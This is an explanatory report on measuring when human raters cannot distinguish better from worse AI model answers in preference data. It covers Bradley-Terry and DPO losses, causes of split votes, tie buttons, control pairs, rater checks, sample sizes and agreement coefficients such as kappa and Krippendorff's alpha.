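# Measuring when human raters cannot tell good from bad model outputs

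## Why people disagree about which of two AI answers is better

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use human judgement to train and test them. Usually, a rater reads a prompt and two model answers, together called a preference pair, and picks the better answer. Raters often disagree about the same pair, and anyone who relies on their choices has to work out why.

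In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is two sentences long: blot the stain, then rinse it with cool water and a wool detergent. Answer B has six numbered steps and a friendlier tone, but step five is to dab on household bleach, which damages wool. Of five people who read both answers, three choose B and two choose A.

If three of five raters prefer an answer that recommends bleach for wool in step five, the most likely explanation is that they skimmed past that step or did not know what bleach does to wool. If neither answer mentioned bleach, the same 3–2 split could come from raters who differ over long and short answers. If the two answers were nearly identical, all five raters could be guessing. Someone who sees only the votes cannot tell which explanation is right. Five raters who are purely guessing split 3–2, in one direction or the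 other, 62.5% of the time. Five independent raters who each have a 70% chance of picking the better answer do so 44% of the time. A single 3–2 split is therefore weak evidence for either guessing or an ability to pick the better answer.

### How votes become training data

Raters' votes matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces answers, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt, and the team broke each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36).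 The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

A vote gives a winner and not a score, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

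$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the scores, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

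For the jumper pair, training on all five votes pulls the reward model towards giving B a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' rewards. If the developer records only the majority winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and nothing in the data shows that the vote was close. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone simplifies comparisons this way, keeping only a chosen and a rejected answer for training.

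*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the formula also assumes about people. It assumes that every answer has one fixed true value, that each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between a rater's biases on the two answers follows the same logistic distribution on every pair. Under those assumptions, an even split can only mean that the answers are close in value. The formula does not separately account for raters who want different things or raters who missed a problem in one of the answers.

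Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the last step of RLHF, which maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved) from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve for the reward and it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model $\pi_\theta$:

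$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ replace the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. DPO uses the votes in the same way as a reward model and makes the same assumptions about raters. Its loss also gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders against the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but it also gives a large weight to wrong labels on pairs the model had ordered correctly.

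### Four causes of a split vote

Sometimes two answers differ in wording but not in quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries were highly random samples from one trained model, and about 80% when one was a random sample and the other was written by a person. Two samples from one model are often about equally good, which leaves a rater little basis for choosing between them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA removed the tie option so that raters would look harder and commit to a choice. On 22% of tasks, the votes still averaged out to roughly zero, showing no clear overall preference.

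The difference in the jumper pair is real, but some raters miss it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists errors among the causes of disagreement, partly because errors are hard to detect and partly because raters differ over how much an error counts. If every rater misses a difference, it can't cause them to disagree.

The third cause is a difference in taste or values. Lambert's lecture shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in tidy couplets and one looser, and which is better is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and judged that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Raters can also share a list of criteria but weigh them differently. Stiennon and colleagues print two summaries of a post about wedding-dress anxiety. Four raters chose the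 one that covers the post broadly but attributes to the writer a doubt she never states, and three chose the one that is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Asking about each criterion separately seems to reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged these separately.

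Differences in values and background can also leave a prompt with more than one acceptable answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or not, with three participants judging three answers to each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval. But participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The 79% could therefore reflect lenient raters as easily as distinct cultural viewpoints. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence of those viewpoints.

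The fourth cause is careless or unstable judgement by raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes as noise, which better task design can reduce. They want researchers to keep and study disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience. But attentive raters can be unstable too. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students in a graduate computer science course judge pairs of answers twice, once by choosing between them and once by scoring each alone. One student's two verdicts on a pair matched only slightly more often than two different students' direct choices did, 60% of the time compared with 59%. If "no preference" counts as compatible with any choice, the figures are 88% and 81%.

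### When raters agree on the worse answer

If all five raters had chosen the answer with the bleach, the label would still be wrong. This is a shared error, a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. Collecting more votes does not remove it, and measures of disagreement cannot reveal it because the raters agree.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a mild case at Anthropic. Researchers there told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead web links.

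Strict rules can also make raters agree without making their ratings meaningful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that classified violence on television and worked hard to get its raters to agree. The raters did agree, but their ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### What "indistinguishable" depends on

A pair of answers is indistinguishable to a group of raters, under given conditions, if they choose each answer about half the time. A group of hurried readers may split evenly on the jumper pair, while five textile conservators would all pick A. The hurried readers might all pick A too if they had ten minutes and a search engine. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code, and encouraged them to check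 claims online.

How often raters agree can depend heavily on the conditions of the comparison. The researchers in the Reddit study agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, though some of that gain may come from people deferring to a colleague. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that most pairs that drew sharp disagreement under one format did not under the other, and very few were ambiguous in every condition they tried. A report that a pair is indistinguishable is therefore incomplete unless it includes who the raters were, how much time they had and what tools they used.

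### Published agreement rates

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two raters comparing the same two answers make the same choice. Some projects report it directly, while others report kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Several projects from 2026 add to the older figures. *AttuneBench* tests emotional intelligence in conversation, *SocialArena* tests social intelligence, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* uses dementia-care dialogues. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, raters compared items on four preset criteria. The rows marked "history" cover models long out of date.

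| Source | Task | Raters | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (history) | Summaries of Reddit posts | Hired raters and researchers | Left out | 77% rater with researcher; 73% between researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (history) | Answers to varied prompts | Screened contractors; a second, unscreened group | No rule given with the figure | 72.6% screened; 77.3% unscreened |
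| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 (history) | Open-ended chat | Crowdworkers with researchers | None in the dataset | About 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | 720 pairs from Anthropic's data | Graduate students, two per pair | "None" allowed | 59%; 81% if "none" fits any choice |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (HelpSteer3) | General, science, code, many languages | Vetted raters, three to five per pair | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
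| *AttuneBench*, 2026 | Emotional conversations | Three raters | Two-way choice | 57.6%; kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026 | Dementia-care dialogue | Three per pair | Three labels | Kappa 0.52 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, 2026 | Comparison on four set criteria | Three raters | Two tie labels, both counted | Kappa 0.71; 70 of 100 unanimous |
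| *SocialArena*, 2026 | Social intelligence | Three per pair | Four labels | 39% unanimous |

Ranking these agreement rates would mean little, partly because raters agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. The voting patterns in *SocialArena* imply that two raters agreed about 57% of the time, nearly the same as in *AttuneBench*. But the *SocialArena* raters were far above the 25% agreement expected from random guessing among four labels, while the *AttuneBench* raters, who had two labels, were barely above the 50% expected by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers in an early OpenAI study agreed about 60% of the time, which is better than it sounds because they were choosing among four options.

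Filtering has an even larger effect. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (which penalises larger disagreements more) of 0.489 for the raw votes. Without changing any judgements, they raised kappa to 0.843 by keeping only the three most similar votes per pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three lay far apart. Also dropping the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3 was calculated after similar filtering, so it measures agreement among the votes that were kept, not how often people agree in general.

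Agreement also depends on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, although they had passed attention checks. In *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80% on 300 preference samples. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better raters, since OpenAI's unscreened contractors agreed with one another more than the screened ones did.

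Many datasets have no disagreement rate to report because each pair has only one label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presented its data as the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompts, with at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. HelpSteer2 already had three to five votes per pair, so that claim needs a narrow reading, but repeated votes are uncommon, mostly because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three votes raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label more comparisons.

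## Collecting ratings so that guessing can be detected

Researchers can train a reward model on one vote per pair, but they can't tell which of those votes were guesses. To find out, they need votes from other raters on the same pairs and some repeat votes from the same rater. It also helps to mix in pairs where they already know the size of the difference in quality. They have to plan all this before collecting the first vote, because most of it can't be reconstructed later.

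### Several raters, random order and repeats

At least three people should judge each pair (or each pair in a random sample, if money is short) without seeing one another's choices. The software should randomly choose which answer appears on the left and store the order with each vote. Raters may still favour one side, but random order keeps that habit from helping either answer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, individual raters chose item A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. If item A was assigned at random, the rater at 70% probably had a habit of picking that side. If it wasn't, the better items may have been in that position more often.

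Showing a rater the same pair twice tests whether they agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistency over time as a sign that the rater has no settled opinion, and inconsistency when the two answers swap places as a sign of carelessness. Projects often repeat a pair later and swap the answers at the same time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators each saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the order reversed, so a changed verdict could have had either cause. Reversing the order in only half of the repeats would help to separate the two causes.

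Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model of what repeats measure. A rater reads a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. Even a careful rater may have no stable preference on a pair, and ends up guessing with probability $\delta$. The chance of the same choice twice is then

$$P(\text{same choice}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta(1-\delta)$$

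A rater who repeats 90% of their choices has $\eta(1-\delta) = 0.8$. This rater could be careless a fifth of the time, or always attentive but unable to tell which answer is better in a fifth of the pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, would repeat every choice and get the maximum value of 1.

The delay matters because people remember what they chose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own earlier questions, one written with access to personal memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 comparisons again with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They chose the same answer on 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better", and on 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

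The study is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, and for the 29 "slightly better" choices from about 41% to 74%. The comparisons come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Raters could also answer "about the same", so someone who guessed would choose their original side again less than 50% of the time. In the main data 18% of judgements were ties, and guessing at that rate would give about 41%. The "slightly better" choices therefore probably contain some real preference, but the sample is too small to rule out guessing. The research team sensibly used only "much better" pairs to test its reward model, though the 15-point gap that supports this choice could easily be chance.

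### Pairs with a known difference

The simplest control is a pair of equivalent answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* asked annotators to rate similarity and included pairs of identical responses, and the annotators got 46 of 48 such judgements right. In a forced-choice preference task, neither answer in such a pair is correct, so the votes should split evenly between left and right. A lean towards one side shows that raters have a habit of choosing it. If raters can declare a tie, the same pair shows whether they do so when they should.

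Raters easily notice when two outputs are identical, and then they know they are being checked. Paraphrases with the same content are harder to recognize as a check, but someone has to establish that they are equally good, and a rater may still have a real preference for one wording.

The other control is a pair in which one answer is a deliberately damaged copy of the other. Researchers in neighbouring fields have used this kind of control for years. *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment* (2017) replaced a run of words in human-written captions with words from another video's caption, using longer runs for longer captions, and hid the damaged captions among the real ones. *QAScore* (2022) applied a significance test to each worker's scores for damaged and undamaged questions. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), damaged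 translations and exact repeats made up about 20% of each batch. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) had workers chat with a deliberately bad model among the real ones and checked whether they scored it lower. These checks do not penalise raters for unusual tastes, because they do not require raters to agree with each other.

Those projects mostly used planted flaws to pass or fail workers. With flaws of several sizes, a project can also measure how small a difference its raters notice. *APEX* (2026) shows how to collect such data. Participants saw an original image beside a degraded one and rated the damage from 1 to 5, over 36 trials in random order, with the software favouring combinations of damage type and severity that had the fewest ratings so far. In a preference task, the rater would instead choose the better of the two answers, and the project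 would plot accuracy against the size of the flaw. Combining the careful-or-coin-flip model with a Bradley-Terry curve gives one plausible shape:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid d) = \frac{1-\eta}{2} + \eta\,\sigma(kd)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the flaw and $k$ is the rater's sensitivity. Accuracy starts at 50% when there is no flaw and levels off at $(1+\eta)/2$. A rater who never gets above 95%, even on the most obvious flaws, is guessing on about 10% of pairs. A rater who reaches 100%, but only on gross flaws, is attentive but not very sensitive. Repeats alone cannot distinguish these two raters.

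For text, the hard part is defining the size of a flaw. In the jumper answer, a spelling mistake is a smaller flaw than hot water, and hot water is probably a smaller flaw than bleach, but they don't vary along a single scale as blur in an image does. Planted flaws may also not turn out as intended. *SLVMEval* (2026) had five crowdworkers check each pair of videos, one of which had a planted degradation. It kept 282 of the 446 pairs in the aesthetics category but only 131 of 446 in technical quality. Workers first chose the better video, then saw the intended answer and had to visit the damaged part before saying whether the damage had worked. That order is worth copying because the first judgement shows whether people notice the flaw unprompted, and the second shows whether it is visible to someone who knows where to look. Discarding every pair on which raters missed the flaw would remove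 the cases the project set out to measure.

### Forced choice, ties and strength of preference

Forced choice gives every rater the same task and makes guessing easy to model, since guesses split evenly. But a single forced vote looks the same whether the rater was certain or had no idea. A tie button lets raters report that they see no difference, but ties partly reflect the rater, because some people use the button much more readily than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% between raters, and those who used ties more agreed less with the consensus.

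Whether a vote is a draw also depends partly on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely than usual on questions that a language model had labelled very easy, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. This suggests that two models of very different ability can give indistinguishable answers to an easy question, so a draw is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

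A strength scale (much better, slightly better, about the same) is probably the best default because it keeps more information than a simple choice and can later be reduced to one. However, people use scales differently, so one rater's "slightly" may be another's "much". Repeats and control items can show how each rater uses the scale. A later part of this report covers statistical models of ties.

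A single tie button is a problem because it merges "equally good", "both bad" and "I cannot tell". *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in many languages, told annotators to pick the better answer if both were good, and to use "Both are equal" only when both were garbage or they could not analyse them. An "equal" rating in that dataset therefore doesn't mean "equally good". Other interfaces separate some of these meanings. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), on synthetic speech, offered "Both Good" and "Both Bad". It also locked the overall choice before asking for detailed ratings, so that raters couldn't revise the choice to fit them. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), on generated video, offered "Tie" and "Cannot Judge".

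| Interface | Equally good | Both bad | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Tie | Both are bad | No button |
| *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* | Both Good | Both Bad | No button |
| *MultiWorldBench* | Tie | Tie | Cannot Judge |
| *PARIKSHA* | Choose the better one | Both are equal | Both are equal |

There is good evidence that the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons measure different things. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Ties made up about 19% of votes and "both are bad" about 17%. The "both are bad" share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the tie share did not change. The stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat in 2024, so people's rankings held steady while their standards rose. If the two buttons had been merged, raters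 would have seemed to be gradually losing the ability to tell the models apart.

A sensible interface would have a scale for raters who have a preference to mark its strength, and three separate buttons for everyone else. A rater who doesn't know what bleach does to wool should be able to press "I cannot tell", so that the project can find someone who does know.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

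Raters can also score each answer alone, and the project can infer from the scores which one they preferred. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that preferences inferred from scores on a seven-point scale matched direct choices in only 40.6% of 500 human comparisons.

Most of the disagreement involved ties: in 45% of cases, one format gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. Only 14.2% of cases were reversals, with one answer ahead on scores and the other ahead in the direct choice. Still, the two formats matched in just 40.6% of cases, not far above the 33% expected if they had been unrelated but had the same overall mix of verdicts. Where both formats produced a winner, they picked different answers about a third of the time. The conflicts also tended to involve answers that raters saw as close in quality, as one would expect if many of these verdicts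 were partly guesses.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students showed a similar pattern, and most of their conflicts came from a tie in one format. Later tests differ on which format is more reliable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, raters agreed more when they made comparisons. Each rater's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for single scores. Some raters gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others 81%. But in *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judging generated videos agreed more when they passed or failed one video at a time (kappa of 0.49) than when they compared two (0.35).

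The most likely explanation is that the single-item tasks were so different. Passing or failing a video for a specific fault, such as a deformed body, leaves less room for interpretation than scoring beauty from 1 to 5. So it makes sense to rate answers one at a time for errors that a rater can name, and to compare them for overall quality. A project that uses both formats should keep the results separate, because a conflict between them is evidence that the two answers are close in quality.

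### Checking and paying individual raters

Each vote should come with a rater code, the order of the answers, the date, the seconds taken and the exact button pressed. Chen and colleagues needed Arena's stored voter codes and timestamps to show that the same voters had become harsher. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, used such records to flag people whose repeated ratings were unusually inconsistent or who gave nearly the same score every time. It also removed responses that came too fast. These checks left 129 of 145 annotators. The cut-off for the flags was 2.5 standard deviations above the group average, which finds unusual people but would miss carelessness that most of the group shared. Marking suspect votes is better than deleting them, since filtering can raise agreement figures a great deal.

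Known-answer items detect guessing more directly, but two are not enough. Someone who guesses on two-way choices will get two out of two right 25% of the time, and five out of five 3% of the time. *Doppelganger* (2026), a study of synthetic sounds, excluded participants only if they missed both of two checks, which removed 3 of 52. If each check had six options like the trials around it, a pure guesser had a 31% chance of staying in the study.

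Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions need a clear answer and must look like the rest of the work. They chose pairs on which a reward model was most certain and tested them on 90 people recruited online. Each person judged nine pairs, including two golden questions, and got a bonus for answering both golden questions correctly. For half the participants, the golden questions contained an extra line telling them which answer to select.

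People who got both natural-looking questions right were correct on 92.2% of their other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the explicit instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The natural questions separated people slightly better, but this is weak evidence because the two gaps differ by only about four points and there were only seven other pairs per person. Those other pairs also all had fairly clear answers, so passing is little evidence of skill on close ones. A reward model used to choose the questions may be confidently wrong wherever most people are wrong, because it learned from human votes. The paper suggests that experts filter the selection, and without that step the questions aren't really known-answer items.

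Checking raters against an expert does a poor job of separating careful raters from guessers when careful people often disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer A on every pair, and the expert also has a 70% chance of choosing it. A careful rater will agree with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three datasets with many close pairs, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 items per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. In the model, repeating items separates the two groups much better. If $\delta$ is 0.2, careful raters repeat their answers 90% of the time and coin-flippers 50%. But this advantage depends on careful people giving stable answers, and the 68% in the memory study suggests that they may not.

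Both papers also model how raters respond to pay. With an all-or-nothing bonus, raters can work just hard enough to pass, and a more precise test lets them aim closer to the pass mark. Extra checks therefore help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that pay proportional to measured quality does better once there are enough checks. With proportional pay, doubling the checks halves the company's loss from not seeing effort directly, while with the bonus it cuts that loss by about a third. These rates are theoretical, and neither paper tests them against how paid raters behave over time.

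### How many judgements are needed

Suppose raters choose one answer 55% of the time in the long run, and a project wants to distinguish this from an even split. With the usual 5% threshold for significance (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of judgements is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-0.5}\right)^2$$

where $q$ is the true share choosing that answer. For $q = 0.55$ this is $(1.398/0.05)^2$, or about 780. A 60% preference takes about 190 judgements and a 70% preference about 47, but a 52% preference takes about 4,900. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a shortcut for a 90% chance of detection, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin over 50%. For 55%, that comes to about 1,050.

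The 780 votes almost always come from many pairs rather than one, so the test shows whether raters prefer one model's answers on average. An even split could still result from strong preferences that cancel out, for example if raters prefer one model on recipes and the other on code.

The 780 judgements also have to be independent. If ten people each make 78 of them, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the data carry about as much information as 160 independent judgements. Spreading the same number of votes across more raters therefore provides more information. Ties also raise the number of votes needed, because the formula counts only votes with a winner. At a 30% tie rate, the project needs about 1,100 votes in total. Lee found that ties are most common where the margins are small.

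Lee recommends first estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. A pilot can rule out a hopeless comparison, but it is unreliable for choosing a sample size. If 28 of 50 people prefer an answer, the true share could plausibly be from about 42% to 69%. It is safer to decide in advance how large a preference would matter and choose a sample size that can detect it.

Finding no significant preference does not show that the answers are indistinguishable. A 50–50 split among 100 independent votes is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 60%. With 780 votes, the range narrows to about 46.5% to 53.5%, and a team that had decided beforehand to ignore preferences weaker than 55% could then reasonably treat the two answers as tied.

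## Calculating agreement between raters

Two models can each win half of the votes even when raters agree about every single pair. Measuring agreement therefore takes a separate calculation, which compares raters with one another. The five people who judged the jumper answers form ten possible pairs of raters. The three who chose B make up three agreeing pairs and the two who chose A make up one, so pairwise agreement on this item is 4 out of 10, or 40%. In general, if $r$ raters judge item $i$ and $r_{ik}$ of them choose option $k$, agreement on that item is

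$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}$$

and the raw agreement $A$ for a dataset is the average over its items.

### Correcting for chance

Raters who never read the answers still agree some of the time. Teaching notes from the University of York discuss a study of caesarean sections in which observers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Random verdicts would give 50% agreement if the observers called half of the operations appropriate, but 68% if they called 80% appropriate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A reader who doesn't know what share they called appropriate can't tell whether the observers agreed more than they would by chance.

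The usual coefficients share one form, $(A - A_e)/(1 - A_e)$, where $A_e$ is chance agreement. They differ in how they estimate $A_e$:

$$A_e^{\text{Cohen}} = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k} \qquad A_e^{\text{Fleiss}} = \sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2} \qquad A_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second rater give label $k$, $\bar p_k$ is the share across all raters, and $q$ is the number of available labels. *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) introduced kappa for two raters. Fleiss published a version for many raters in 1971. The example data, in which six raters gave each of 30 psychiatric patients one of five diagnoses, is still available through the R Project's *diagnoses {irr}*. AC1 comes from *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet,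 2008).

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average difference between two votes on the same item and $D_e$ is the average difference between two votes drawn from the whole dataset. In an example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1. Meg uses 1 twice, Owen uses it four times, and they agree on six items. The same ten items give quite different values:

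| Coefficient | Chance agreement for Meg and Owen | Data it suits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Not used | Any | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | Two raters who both judge every item | 0.09 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | The same number of votes on every item | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56, with a small-sample correction | Missing votes, ordered scales | 0.10 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.42 | Two or more raters, very uneven labels | 0.31 |

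Alpha handles missing votes by weighting the comparisons so that each vote counts once, however many other votes the item has. Items with only one vote are excluded. Alpha can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. In a second example from Krippendorff, with four observers and 41 of 48 possible votes, alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered names and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

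*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) added partial credit for disagreements between two raters on an ordered scale. Linear weights count the steps between two ratings, and quadratic weights square that number. On a five-point preference scale with quadratic weights, a disagreement between the two ends counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring points. The choice of weights affects the result. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights for the same counts.

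Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa when everyone has rated every item, and Krippendorff's alpha otherwise. This is a sensible default, but the condition for Fleiss' kappa is stricter than necessary. Its formula uses only the vote counts, so different people can rate different items as long as each item gets the same number of votes.

### Two-way choices and ties

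For a forced choice between two answers, the software can flip a coin to decide which answer it records as number 1. Each rater then picks number 1 half the time in the long run, whatever their tastes. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{A - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2A - 1$$

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 all reduce to this formula when the two labels are equally common, and alpha comes very close in a large dataset. Percent agreement contains the same information as kappa in this case, although Kraus and Kroll advise against reporting it. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators picked the same answer 72.1% of the time. The formula gives 0.442, and the reported Fleiss' kappa is 0.421. A gap of that size would arise if annotators chose one of the two recorded labels about 60% of the time.

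The meaning of the labels matters more than the choice of coefficient. Suppose two raters agree on 72% of pairs, and each prefers the newer model's answer 80% of the time. If the answers are randomly numbered, kappa is 0.44. If the project records the winning model's name instead, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.125 for the same votes. The second calculation treats the raters' shared preference for the newer model as chance, so kappa reflects only how well they agree about the exceptions. If they didn't know which model wrote which answer, that preference must have come from the answers, so the first calculation is the better measure of shared judgement.

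The order of the answers on the screen should also be randomized separately for each rater. Two raters who choose the left-hand answer 70% of the time out of habit will agree on 58% of pairs if they both see each pair in the same order.

A tie option changes the chance level. If raters call a share $t$ of pairs ties and otherwise split evenly between the two answers, chance agreement is

$$A_e = t^2 + \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

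If two raters split their non-tie votes evenly between two outputs, the agreement expected by chance is 50% with no ties, 37% when 18% of votes are ties, and 33% when a third are. It rises to 66% when 80% of votes are ties. An agreement rate of 60% therefore gives a kappa of 0.20 with no ties, 0.37 with 18% ties, and −0.18 with 80% ties.

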